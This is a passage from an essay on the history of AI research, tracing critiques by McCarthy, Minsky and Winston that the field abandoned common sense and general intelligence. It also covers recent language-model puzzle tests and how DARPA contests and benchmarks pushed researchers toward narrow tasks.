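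McCarthy admitted that he had not achieved this. People also make mistakes at it, and McCarthy made one himself. He had written that if the boat could carry three people, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not. According to a note from September 2003, Joohyung Lee proved that five of each could cross.

### Contests and short-term aims

McCarthy thought that contests and funders had drawn researchers away from these problems. In a 1989 draft, he complained that chess programming had taken on the characteristics "of a sport and of a business". In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published in *Science* the month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he compared chess programming to fruit fly races and explained what chess programmers had given up.

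Early chess programs, like human players, examined only the more promising moves. Programmers dropped this in about 1969 because the programs sometimes discarded good moves and computers could examine all forty or so moves in a position. One early Soviet program skipped a move if it resembled one that had failed in a parallel position, unless something had changed. Programmers abandoned that too. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse them somewhat separately before considering how they interact, whereas chess programs considered only the whole position. McCarthy imagined chess on an 8-by-32 board, which he thought people would play almost as well as the normal game, while programs would be unable to search deeply.

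McCarthy wanted tournaments to impose severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a single design of machine. IBM claimed on its web pages that Deep Blue did not use AI at all. Richard Korf called this claim inaccurate and harmful to the field in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997). Later chess programs partly supported McCarthy's view. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, although its training took a great deal of computation. Kasparov wrote of AlphaZero that machine dominance had not ended the role of chess as "a laboratory of cognition".

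McCarthy recalled telling a programme manager at DARPA in the 1970s that a student's work on chess combinations would help computers recognise complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this, but asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support" when he published his dissertation. Later, in *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy attacked a "recent fad" for demanding practical results from all research within three years. He said the people who demanded such results weren't getting them, and were learning much less than they would from a more scientific approach.

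In his 2004 slides, McCarthy wrote that all the early workers aimed for human-level AI, and that AI as an industrial technology "with limited goals" arrived in the 1970s. He doubted that much of the short-term research was on any path to human-level AI, and added, "Indeed the researchers don't claim it." That remark somewhat weakens his accusation, because researchers who made no such claim had chosen a different aim and were not necessarily mistaken about what AI was. He also gave no figures for how many such researchers there were.

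In 2005 he published a short manifesto, *The Future of AI*, which took the complaint about short-term aims to DARPA and the National Science Foundation, two main funders of American AI research. It named two things that programs could not do then but have since done: play Go at master level and learn science from the internet.

Computers mastered Go first. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, beat the European champion in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. McCarthy had been right that a Go program would have to concentrate on promising moves, because there are up to 361 to choose from. AlphaGo used a neural network to suggest them. But he had also written that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary", and AlphaGo's builders did not program it to do so. The example suited his argument about contests better than his argument about common sense,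 because Go is a bounded problem by his own definition. Its rules settle which facts are relevant before play begins.

Learning science from the internet is a much better example of what McCarthy meant, because nobody can list in advance the facts a reader will need to understand a page of science. In 2007 McCarthy wrote that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Large language models are now trained on text that includes much of the public web, and they can explain the science in it and apply it to new problems. They can also search for a recent article and use it in an answer. McCarthy hoped a program would learn by adding sentences to a store of facts that people could inspect, but these models do not learn that way.

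### If logic was the wrong remedy

McCarthy wanted to solve these problems with mathematical logic, which he had favoured since proposing the Advice Taker in 1958. Minsky, who also put common sense at the centre of AI, thought logic was the wrong tool for it. McCarthy granted that people do not seem to use logic as their basic internal language, and that something else might work better for AI, but he thought the problems he had listed would apply "to any approach to human-level AI". In his view, researchers who used other methods would also have to face elaboration tolerance, and "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet". In the 2004 slides he wrote that neural networks "should work eventually", though they would need a more general approach.

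In a September 2007 interview with Nilsson for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy*, McCarthy said that representing common sense knowledge, "either in logic or some other way", was still unsolved, or at best partly solved. He added, "I think logic is fundamental." The systems that now deal with open-ended requests are neural networks. A language model can mark the barometer answers and suggest others without anyone having listed facts about janitors for it. The barometer question is too famous to be a fair test, but people constantly bring these models problems that no programmer has prepared for.

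McCarthy's diagnosis may still be right even if his remedy was wrong. MYCIN did lack the ability he described, and systems that have more of it are far more general. But in one of the 2004 slides he also asked whether "more of the same" would produce human-level AI, giving as examples computers a thousand times faster, more facts for Cyc and "Bigger neural nets?" He answered no, and thought fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary. Language models did need new ideas, including the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. But much of their improvement came from making networks bigger and training them on more text with more computation, so his prediction looks largely wrong.

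The diagnosis may also explain too much, since one can blame almost any mistake a program makes on a lack of common sense. McCarthy's puzzle variations are a stricter test because their answers can be checked. Adam Ishay and Joohyung Lee gave them to language models in *LLM+AL* (2025). In tests from May 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved none and GPT-4 solved three. That September, o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, solved seven.

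These models are now very old. A puzzle in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several mental skills in each task, tests newer ones in a similar way. A person weighing 60 kilograms has to cross a river with a wolf, a goat, a cabbage and a dove, on a raft that holds 70 kilograms. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kilograms each, and the cabbage and the dove weigh 1 each. As in the traditional puzzle, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage if left alone together. Holding the dove provides 5 kilograms of lift. The traditional puzzle takes seven crossings, but this one can be solved in three. The person takes the wolf, the cabbage and the dove, at an effective 67 kilograms, then returns alone and fetches the goat. Four leading models from the spring of 2026 averaged 0.796 out of 1, with partial credit, so they handled most of the change, though not reliably.

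Smaller models have particular trouble with withdrawn facts. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. When a candidate with both lost priority, that candidate was still the right choice, but the models' average accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 46.7 per cent. When the withdrawal should have changed the answer, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time. Many had apparently dropped the conclusion along with one of the reasons for it. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised accuracy from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same. These were open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, so the result is little evidence about the best AI.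 It does support McCarthy's claim that the problem is not unique to logic.

Neither test puts a model fully in the common sense informatic situation, because the question supplies most of the relevant facts. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this distinction between default reasoning from given premises and common sense reasoning, which also uses knowledge of the world. Researchers find bounded problems easier to mark and to train on. According to *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning whose conclusions may later have to be withdrawn, tools for testing and training such reasoning are much less developed than those for mathematics and code, where software can check answers exactly.

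Logic may still be useful as a tool. In the system that Ishay and Lee built, a language model writes out the common sense facts that McCarthy had found so hard to write down, such as the fact that crossing the river changes where the boat is, and translates them into a formal language. A logic program then searches for the puzzle's solution. The system solved seven of McCarthy's variations without help, as many as o1-preview, and the rest needed an average of 3.1 corrections by hand.

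One of McCarthy's reasons for preferring logic still applies despite the success of neural networks. He wrote in 2004 that if logic led to human-level AI, people would understand how to represent the information needed to achieve goals, whereas a learning system might reach the same performance "without the understanding". A person can read the rule about birds in a program that uses circumscription and see which exceptions it excludes by default, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a large language model.

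## Minsky and Winston: common sense, many methods and stories

Minsky agreed with McCarthy that AI programs lacked common sense, but he did not believe that logic or any other single technique would supply it. He was also much ruder about his colleagues than McCarthy was. In a speech at Boston University in spring 2003, he said AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". *Wired* reported the remark that May, and people were still arguing about it two years later.

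### The Boston University speech

According to Wired, Minsky accused researchers of giving up on building a machine that could think for itself. He said the builders of expert systems had to start again for each new kind of problem because their programs never accumulated common sense knowledge. He called small robots the worst fad in the field and complained that graduate students spent years soldering and repairing them instead of making them more intelligent.

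Minsky still held this view in May 2011, when he spoke on a panel for MIT's 150th anniversary. In MIT's transcript, *Brains, Minds and Machines*, he describes students "slaving over robots that play basketball, or soccer, or dance" without making the robots smarter. He asked why there were no robots to send in and fix the reactors at Fukushima after the nuclear accident that March. He answered that robotics had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s, and then something went wrong.

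Wired also printed replies from researchers, who pointed to programs that worked. Stuart Russell, whose textbook would later summarise the critics' case, found Minsky's comments surprising and disappointing. He said the previous fifteen years had been very exciting, with great progress in learning, vision, robotics and reasoning. The story's examples included software that learns from past transactions to detect credit card fraud. Tom Mitchell, then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, described systems that find subtle patterns in huge amounts of data. Brooks, by then director of MIT's AI laboratory, suspected Minsky meant him, and said robotics was driving advances in computer vision. Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003) noted that the targets of the speech felt "a bit insulted", though nobody seemed very surprised.

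These replies disprove "brain-dead" if it means that the field had stopped making progress. They are weaker against the underlying complaint, because a fraud detector is a narrow program, and one would expect such successes if researchers had left general intelligence for more useful work. Mitchell partly conceded this. He said the question was how to get from such systems to an integrated, autonomous agent, and in 1996 he had himself complained about programs that learn one thing and stop. Davies, an AI researcher who called Minsky his hero, was similarly divided in *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped* (2005). He felt "slammed" by the speech but had grown dissatisfied with much of the field's work for the same reason.

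Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) raised a different objection, that people keep changing what counts as intelligence. In the 1960s they said that computers would never beat people at chess because chess took intelligence, and when computers started winning, they decided that it didn't. This is a fair criticism of some sceptics, but it hardly applies to Minsky or McCarthy. McCarthy presented his paper on the Advice Taker, "Programs with Common Sense", in 1958, long before any program played chess well.

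The attack on robots is the weakest part of the speech. *Putting Minsky and Brooks Together* (Hearn, 2003), the notice for a talk at MIT that April, describes Minsky and Brooks as leaders of opposing traditions but says both were after human-level AI. Brooks thought human intelligence was too hard to study directly, and proposed starting with machines about as capable as insects. This was a plan for reaching general intelligence, even if one doubts that it would work. At the MIT panel, the neuroscientist Emilio Bizzi cited humanoid robots as a reason for optimism. He argued that people who try to build a machine that can plan and imitate have to face the computational problems involved.

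### Many ways to think

Minsky had already begun developing an alternative. In April 2002, he and about twenty other researchers met for two days on St. Thomas, in the US Virgin Islands, to discuss how to build a machine with common sense. *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (Minsky, Singh and Sloman, 2004) reported the results. Push Singh was a doctoral student working with Minsky at MIT, and Aaron Sloman was a professor at the University of Birmingham.

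They began with a history much like Nilsson's. Common sense was "once a principal goal" of AI, but most researchers had retreated from it. Each had developed a technique that did well on some class of problem and poorly on almost everything else. The supporters of neural networks, logic, statistical inference and genetic programming (which breeds programs by variation and selection) each expected their technique to replace most of the others, but Minsky and his co-authors were convinced that none would ever be best.

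A system that uses many techniques needs a way to choose among them. Minsky suggested sorting problems by how many causes affect the outcome and how large an effect each one has. Statistical methods suit the problem of deciding whether a patch of an image shows skin or cloud, because the answer depends on many pixels that each matter little. Logic is more suitable for checking whether a computer program is correct, because the result depends on relatively few parts in an intricate arrangement, and changing a single bit can ruin it. Reasoning about other people may fall between the two, and for this he favoured comparing the situation with earlier cases. He marked problems with many large causes as intractable and advised finding a better representation for them.

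This was only a first draft, and the paper acknowledges that techniques often work outside their assigned places. For example, statistical methods had already replaced rules in analysing sentence grammar.

Singh proposed building and testing the system in a simulated world. It resembled the old blocks world, but several simulated people would live in it, so a program would also face social problems. In one of the paper's scenarios, a child wants a block and first considers whether he can reach it, which takes spatial reasoning and some knowledge of his own body. The block is too far away, so he wonders whether a playmate could hand it to him. Then the playmate starts to take the block for herself, and the child solves this problem by offering her a block he doesn't need in exchange.

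Minsky called each of these approaches a way to think, meaning a combination of the knowledge, style of reasoning, goals and memories that suit one type of problem. The system picks one by identifying the type of problem. Processes called critics then detect signs of failure and either adapt the current approach or suggest another. Several ways to think run in parallel, so when the spatial approach fails, the social one already has its own description of the situation.

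Minsky also divided the mind into six layers. The paper describes the layers and the block scenario separately, but its definitions suggest how each layer would work in the scenario. At the reactive layer, the child reaches for the block. At the deliberative layer, he predicts that stretching further would knock the tower over. At the reflective layer, he examines that reasoning and notices that every plan so far has assumed he must fetch the block himself. At the self-reflective layer, he considers his abilities more broadly, including how short his arms are and how often he knocks things over. At the self-conscious layer, he compares himself with his playmate and thinks about how she sees him. At the top layer, self-ideals, he judges the options by the standards he has picked up from people he admires. Snatching the block might be quickest, but they wouldn't approve, so he offers a trade.

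Some participants asked why one reflective layer would not be enough. Minsky replied that theories which still explained so little should have more parts, and that simplifying could come later. This principle is risky because a theory with enough parts can explain almost anything after the fact. Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum raised a more practical objection: the group had largely agreed on an architecture, but its components were still unclear, and somebody needed to draw up a good list of ways to think.

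Sloman's contribution was easier to test. He wrote a series of short scenarios about a person getting a box from a high shelf. In the first, a ladder is already in place. In later ones, the ladder is too far to one side, lying across the room, or too short to reach the shelf at a safe angle. By the seventh, there is no ladder and the person has to build one from rungs and rails. The system must also explain its actions. If someone asks why it is climbing the ladder, "To get the box" is a sensible answer, while "To get to the top of the ladder" is true but doesn't explain why it wants to be there. Like McCarthy's variations on the missionaries puzzle, these scenarios test whether a program can handle changed circumstances.

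Participants disagreed about whether to start with a simulated world or a useful product such as a search engine. Ben Kuipers of the University of Texas worried about starting with a product because, in his view, most previous projects had ended when somebody found a set of ad hoc tricks that worked well enough, without making more general progress. The pattern he described helps explain how the field could drift towards narrow programs without anyone deciding that it should.

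The group still wanted an application that would attract funding and that nobody could build without human-level common sense. Several participants settled on a personal teaching machine, inspired by an intelligent book in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. It would talk with its users in ordinary language, explain things at the right level, and help them choose a house or decide whether to see a doctor. People now use large language models for all these purposes. Either the models have a good deal of the common sense the participants had in mind, or the application needed less of it than they thought. Either way, engineers did not build the models from a catalogue of ways to think.

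Minsky also misjudged how much structure a learning system would need at the start. He criticised the growing popularity of "baby machines", systems meant to become highly competent from very little initial structure. He thought nobody yet knew how to build one, and that such projects had failed because they began with inadequate ways of learning, though he did not call the idea itself unsound. The paper includes the remark "You cannot teach algebra to a cat." Language models start with a designed network and a training procedure, but their designers supply almost none of the explicit knowledge about plans, space and other people that Minsky expected such systems to need. The models acquire that knowledge from data.

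### Winston on what went wrong

Winston spoke last at the MIT panel in 2011. Minsky had run out of time before assessing the past twenty years of progress in AI, so Winston offered to simulate Minsky's assessment, apparently by staying silent. He then gave his own, more detailed explanation and dated the trouble to the 1980s.

Winston said the first thing to go wrong was that AI turned out to be useful, which led to a "commercial distraction" from which the field never recovered. He had started several companies, so he knew the distraction at first hand. The end of the Cold War also made sponsors, who had once liked to be "princes of science", more interested in short-term goals and demonstrations. Minsky remembered the earlier climate. When he and McCarthy had summer jobs at Bell Laboratories in the early 1950s, someone told them not to work on any problem that would take less than thirty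 years.

The third development, which Winston thought the most insidious, was "mechanistic Balkanization", his term for AI's split into communities organised around mechanisms instead of problems. Neural networks, genetic algorithms and probabilistic inference each got their own conferences. People who attend such conferences tend to work on problems that their mechanism can already handle, and neglect the fundamental ones. Universities then advertised jobs in the same categories. Winston illustrated this with a nightmare in which Jesus applied to MIT and got the standard rejection letter, with a note that the department was not looking for a theologian that year.

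Winston's explanation is more specific than Minsky's insult and easier to check, because there are records of conference programmes and job advertisements, but he gave no counts. Not all the panellists shared his view. In their opening statements, only Minsky and Winston argued that AI had gone wrong and should change direction, while the others mostly discussed biology, language and movement. Press coverage gave the impression that the whole panel agreed. Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* reproduces a Technology Review report that the panellists called for a return to research driven more by curiosity than by narrow applications.

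Winston and Beal (2009) had been more hopeful in *The New Frontier of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, their introduction to four papers in the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems. They described researchers who were combining various approaches in pursuit of "human-like breadth, flexibility, and resilience", which are roughly the abilities to do many things, adapt to new circumstances, and keep working when something goes wrong. McCarthy's cholera example showed that MYCIN lacked all three.

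### Stories and perception

Winston approached general intelligence by asking why people are more intelligent than other primates. *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis* (2011) begins its answer with the linguist Noam Chomsky's suggestion that only humans can combine two concepts into a third without limit. Winston thought this ability let people describe events and string the descriptions together into stories. They could work backwards through a story to explain what had happened, work forwards to predict what would happen next, and blend old stories to imagine things they had never seen. The strong story hypothesis is that the mechanisms behind these abilities set human intelligence apart.

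The evidence from prehistory is thin. Winston relied on the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall, who believes that humans became symbolic thinkers rather suddenly, perhaps 50,000 to 70,000 years ago. Other scholars dispute this, and Winston said "who knows?" when he told the story at MIT. The argument also has a gap, because an ability that separates people from chimpanzees is not necessarily the one that machines lack most. Chimpanzees see, climb and handle objects very well, and engineers have found those abilities extremely hard to reproduce.

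Winston's second idea, the directed perception hypothesis, partly fills this gap. It holds that people get much of their common sense by applying their senses to real or imagined events. Asked whether John touched Mary when he kissed her, most people seem to answer by picturing the kiss. Winston also recalled being puzzled when a friend told him never to wear gloves when using a table saw. Once he imagined the blade catching a glove, he needed no further explanation.

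Winston concluded that it was "ill advised" to depend on the web for common sense, because people know many things that they were never told and are unlikely to find written down. Language models have learned much more common sense from text than he expected. They can answer the question about the kiss and explain the danger of the gloves, though neither is a very good test, since stories about kissing are common and safety manuals warn about gloves. The hypothesis may still be right about people, who learn to use saws without first reading the huge amount of text that language models are trained on.

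### Genesis

Winston and his students at MIT built a program called Genesis to explore these ideas. It read short plot summaries written in simple English and answered questions about things the summaries did not state.

The version of *Macbeth* given to Genesis is about twenty sentences long. Macbeth murders Duncan, a friend of another nobleman, Macduff. Later, Macduff kills Macbeth. The summary does not give Macduff's reason or mention revenge. Genesis first translated the sentences into internal descriptions of actions, goals, relationships and so on. It then applied rules that the researchers had written in English. One rule was that anyone who harms a person also harms that person's friends, so Genesis inferred that Macbeth had harmed Macduff. It also inferred that this angered Macduff. Another rule, used only when the story offered no other explanation, was that anger may lead someone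 to kill. Genesis used this rule to connect Macduff's anger to Macbeth's death.

The result was a network of events and their causes. Genesis searched it for larger patterns, which the researchers had also supplied. They defined revenge as one person harming another, which leads the second to harm the first, possibly through a long chain of events. The links from Duncan's murder to Macbeth's death fit this definition. Genesis also found a Pyrrhic victory, because the murder that made Macbeth king eventually led to his death.

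Using the same approach, Genesis also identified revenge in a summary of the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia, which followed the relocation of a war memorial. It classified this revenge as an escalation, whereas it had classified Macduff's as tit for tat. When the researchers configured the program with an allegiance to Russia, it described the attack as teaching Estonia a lesson. The summary identified the attacker only as "someone", and Genesis inferred the link to Russia, so its conclusion was a plausible reading of the story and not evidence about who was responsible.

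Winston was pleased that Genesis needed so little knowledge, only about two dozen common sense rules and a dozen patterns. He contrasted it with the "bulldozer" computing of Deep Blue and Watson, which used enormous computing power on a narrow problem. But the researchers had written every rule, so they had decided in advance which facts about friendship and anger would matter, much as people had done for the General Problem Solver. They also concentrated on only about two dozen stories, and the program's parser could not handle complicated sentences. Genesis covered more subjects than MYCIN, since it applied one set of rules to both Shakespeare and international conflict, but it could do far less with any of them.

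A separate vision program was supposed to provide the perception. It learned to recognise actions such as jumping, giving and taking in video. To determine whether a student who was given a ball had taken it, Genesis could have the vision program retrieve a recording of someone giving a ball and detect a "take" in the same scene. Winston admitted that this demonstration did not work regularly, and that kissing and table saws were still too hard.

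The group kept extending Genesis. *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System* (Winston, 2014) describes a version that read stories of 20 to 100 simple sentences and modelled characters' personality traits. In his lecture *The Story Understanding Story*, Winston explained how the program could draw analogies between wars. *The Genesis Enterprise* (Winston and Holmes, December 2018) still proposed using models of story understanding to take AI "to another level". Language models soon became far better at reading stories, using the huge quantities of text that Winston had tried to do without. He had foreseen that researchers would eventually have to combine large amounts of knowledge with humanlike finesse, and called this "the hardest problem we face".

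### One complaint and four cures

| Critic | What was missing | Whom or what he blamed | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Broad competence that could extend to new jobs | The difficulty of general AI and the usefulness of specialised methods | Educable systems that learn to use specialised programs as tools |
| McCarthy | The ability to act when nobody has fixed the relevant facts in advance | Contests, short-term funding and narrower definitions of AI | Formal logic that allows for exceptions, context and new facts |
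| Minsky | Common sense, and the ability to switch when one approach fails | Faith in single techniques, and fads such as small robots | Many representations and ways to think, with critics to manage them |
| Winston | An account of what makes human thinking different | Commercial success, short-term sponsors and communities built around mechanisms | Programs that understand stories and draw on perception |

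The critics agreed that narrow programs were useful and that too few people were working on anything broader, but they proposed conflicting remedies. McCarthy considered logic fundamental, while Minsky treated it as one method among many. Nilsson wanted to start with a small set of abilities and educate the system. This sounds much like the baby machines that Minsky criticised, although Nilsson said the initial set had to be "extensive". At the St. Thomas meeting, Ken Forbus contrasted Minsky's plan with Soar, whose designers had tried to unify components instead of accumulating them.

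Even Minsky and Winston, who were colleagues at MIT, disagreed. Winston had once praised Minsky for refusing to look for a single "right way", but in *The Right Way* (Winston, 2012) he called his own programme exactly that. His 2011 paper on stories counted Minsky's layered theory among the approaches that had made important contributions but not yet shown any "light at the end of the tunnel". He still saw a connection to the theory, likening Genesis's use of common sense rules to Minsky's lower layers and its search for patterns such as revenge to reflective thinking.

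These disagreements weaken the charge if it means that researchers knew how to pursue general intelligence and chose not to. A young researcher who took all four critics seriously in 2005 would have had four research programmes to choose from and little evidence that any of them worked. The disagreements do not show that the goal was wrong, or that the field was giving it enough attention.

### What counts as a single method?

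Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* reports that Minsky accused his colleagues of "physics envy", the wish to reduce the intricacies of the brain to simple formulae. He believed that the mind has many methods for coping with even one simple problem. Whether later AI has proved him wrong depends on what counts as a method.

Suppose six friends ask a large language model to split a restaurant bill, and one of them arrived just in time for dessert. The model may do some arithmetic, consider what the others would think fair, and write a short program to check the total. It would then have used several methods to reach its answer, but its training is close to a single method, because one network acquired all three skills, mostly by learning to predict text.

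The symposium paper makes it fairly clear which sense Minsky meant, since its examples of single methods are neural networks, logic, genetic programming and statistical inference. By that standard, he underestimated how much one method could do. He had assigned neural networks to problems with many small causes, but language models also solve logic puzzles and reason about people's motives. One can defend his claim by counting every strategy inside a network as a separate method, but the claim then becomes very hard to refute. It also no longer implies that researchers should build the variety by hand, which was the practical point of the symposium.

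Combining techniques can still help. AlphaGo paired neural networks with a search through possible moves, and language models often do better when they can run other software. But in Ishay and Lee's tests on McCarthy's puzzles, longer reasoning by a single model worked as well as adding a logic program, though the comparison covers few puzzles and old models.

A more direct test would keep the training the same but limit the system's alternatives during use. Researchers could stop the system from calling other software, or make it persist with its first approach even when it was failing, and measure how much the range of tasks it could do shrank. A large loss from the second restriction would support Minsky's belief that general intelligence depends on switching between ways to think, even if people don't have to design each one.

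## Did mainstream research turn to narrow tasks?

Nilsson, McCarthy, Minsky and Winston all described a retreat from general intelligence, but none of them counted papers, grants or jobs. Others have studied how the field chose its problems and judged its results. Their evidence supports much of the complaint, but it also shows that government funders caused part of the change and that some researchers kept working on general systems throughout.

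### How a benchmark works

Since the late 1980s, AI researchers have increasingly judged programs by their scores on benchmarks. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a standard set of data, a measure of error and a public ranking. One of their examples is MNIST, in which a program must identify the handwritten digit in a small image. Everyone trains their program on the same images and tests it on others it has not seen, so a program that had only memorised the training images would do badly.

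With *n* test images, the program's error is

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the program, *x*ᵢ is an image, *y*ᵢ is the correct digit, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A program that misreads 200 of 10,000 images has an error of 0.02, or 2 per cent. If the test images are a large random sample and had no influence on the program, it should also misread about 2 per cent of other images from the same source. The best programs now misread only about 0.13 per cent, so researchers regard MNIST as solved.

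Machine learning researchers call this ability to handle new examples "generalisation", which is confusing in a debate about general intelligence. A program that reads digits generalises if it recognises a 7 in a stranger's handwriting, but it may be useless with letters. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that a score by itself supports conclusions only about performance on the problem tested. Broader conclusions require further assumptions, and evidence for them.

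A ranking on one task also does not reward breadth. Suppose one program gets 5 per cent of words wrong when it transcribes speech and can do nothing else, while another gets 7 per cent wrong but can also read handwriting and plan a delivery route. The first program wins the speech benchmark, so if the second program's developers want to win next year, they have good reason to drop its other abilities.

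### DARPA and the speech contests

The US government did much to spread this way of working. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the change from archives and 45 interviews, including some with the officials responsible. In the early 1960s J. C. R. Licklider, who directed DARPA's first computing programmes, believed the agency should fund "people, not projects". DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, much of which went to Minsky. For about three decades, leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received millions of dollars a year with few conditions.

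The officials in charge often lacked the expertise to assess the work. In the 1980s, they judged presentations partly by how nervous the speaker seemed and how other researchers in the room reacted. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's builders, recalled that outsiders considered the funding system highly political, because a student of Newell, Simon or Minsky was automatically "in". The freedom the critics remembered was therefore unusual and had mostly gone to a small group that included some of the critics.

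In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, had only a small budget for speech recognition. The subject had a poor reputation, and in 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had compared its appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Sears proposed a contest in which programs would transcribe recordings that were new to them. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to disclose its methods.

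Another programme manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987 with two programs. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered one that relied on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics to find the most probable words for a sequence of sounds. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won clearly.

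Koch and Peterson argue that these contests changed what counted as progress. DARPA chose the problems and split them into measurable tasks, and researchers became engineers who improved accuracy on those tasks instead of scientists trying to build a general intelligence. Koch and Peterson are outside the critics' group and their argument strongly supports the critics, but it doesn't quite fit Winston's explanation. Winston blamed communities that had formed around mechanisms such as neural networks, whereas DARPA organised its contests around problems and let the mechanisms compete. The resulting work was still narrow because the problems were narrow.

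Other parts of the field soon copied the idea. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put several datasets online for anyone to use. Bell Laboratories released MNIST in 1993, and conferences began to run competitions without DARPA. Researchers also published their test data, which statisticians would have kept hidden. Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by the usual rules of statistics they should not have worked. Eventually, researchers usually had to beat the previous best score to publish at the main machine learning conferences.

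### Why small gains paid

A hypothetical doctoral student in 2000 is choosing between two projects. In the first, the student adjusts the best existing speech recogniser until its error rate falls from 10 to 9.7 per cent. The result fits in one row of a table, and a referee can understand it in a minute. In the second, the student builds a robot that learns errands. After two years it does four errands badly, and no ranking exists for it to enter. The second project is much closer to what Nilsson wanted, but the first is more likely to lead to a publication and a job.

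Koch and Peterson also describe this incentive, arguing that when research is considered important for beating the best score, the safest career choice is to make small improvements to the current best method. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI evaluation, repeats their argument and their view that this incentive helps explain why several other methods faded once deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, took over.

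Brooks had complained about the same pressure in 1996, in the panel statement by Selman and colleagues. He said researchers were "trapped by our funding sources", to which they constantly had to show incremental progress, and that a new approach might do worse than existing ones for many years before it overtook them. His example was speech recognition, where every competitive program by then used hidden Markov models. These programs made more errors than people wanted, and a different microphone could disrupt them. Brooks challenged his colleagues to build a recogniser on very different principles.

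Some small gains may not be real. On a test of 1,000 words, a program with an error rate of 4.5 per cent makes only five fewer mistakes than one with an error rate of 5 per cent, and that difference could be luck. The paper *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above rankings, cites research showing that the choice of test set can decide which method looks best. Random variation between training runs can also be larger than the reported improvement.

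Still, a public score can help an unfashionable method. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a competition to classify photographs from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. The design was close to one from 1989, but graphics cards had allowed its builders to increase the number of adjustable values from about 10,000 to 60 million. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalled a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thought people began to change their minds only after seeing striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood.

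### What researchers published in 1990

Benchmarks spread mostly after 1987, so they can't explain a retreat that Minsky dated to the 1970s. Paul Cohen of the University of Massachusetts recorded what researchers were doing before benchmarks became dominant. In *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1991), he classified 150 of the 160 papers from the 1990 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). One person read all 160 and left out ten that he did not understand or that did not fit the categories. The AAAI had already selected the 160 papers from 926 submissions.

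| What the paper did | Papers out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Presented one or more algorithms | 84 |
| Presented a system | 45 |
| Described trials beyond a single example | 63 |
| Demonstrated performance in some way | 45 |
| Stated a hypothesis or prediction | 25 |
| Compared the performance of different techniques | 24 |
| Assessed how well a technique covered different problems | 4 |

The last row is the most relevant to generality. The other 146 papers did not necessarily have narrow aims, since a method for planning or reasoning may apply to many subjects, but hardly any of them include a check of how many subjects their method applies to.

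Cohen found two groups of papers with little overlap. The larger group, with 104 papers, dealt with formal models and algorithms, usually with abstract examples or none. Typical problems were the blocks world and the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Another 37 papers described systems for larger and more realistic tasks, but many gave only one example of the system at work. Eight papers combined the two approaches.

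The papers do not quite fit the critics' description of the field. Few were about finished commercial tools, and some dealt with McCarthy's own subject, nonmonotonic reasoning. Ronald Brachman, who gave an invited lecture at the conference, complained that researchers had mostly not tried their nonmonotonic techniques on problems of realistic size. Researchers were still presenting work on common sense at the field's main American conference, but much of it had become a technical speciality with its own toy problems.

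Papers can also look narrower than the projects behind them. Milind Tambe and Paul Rosenbloom presented a way to limit the time a program spends checking which of its rules apply. They restricted how rules could describe objects, so that the time for each rule grew only in proportion to its number of conditions. This specialised result served a general architecture, Soar, which Rosenbloom helped create and which relies on rules for everything it does.

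Cohen's figures also suggest why whole systems did badly once scores became important. Among the papers that described a series of trials, 91 per cent of those about models and algorithms demonstrated performance, compared with 36 per cent of those about systems. Showing that an algorithm works on an abstract problem is much easier than showing that a complete system works on a realistic one. A conference that requires measured performance will therefore tend to favour work on components, even if its committee does not oppose research on general intelligence.

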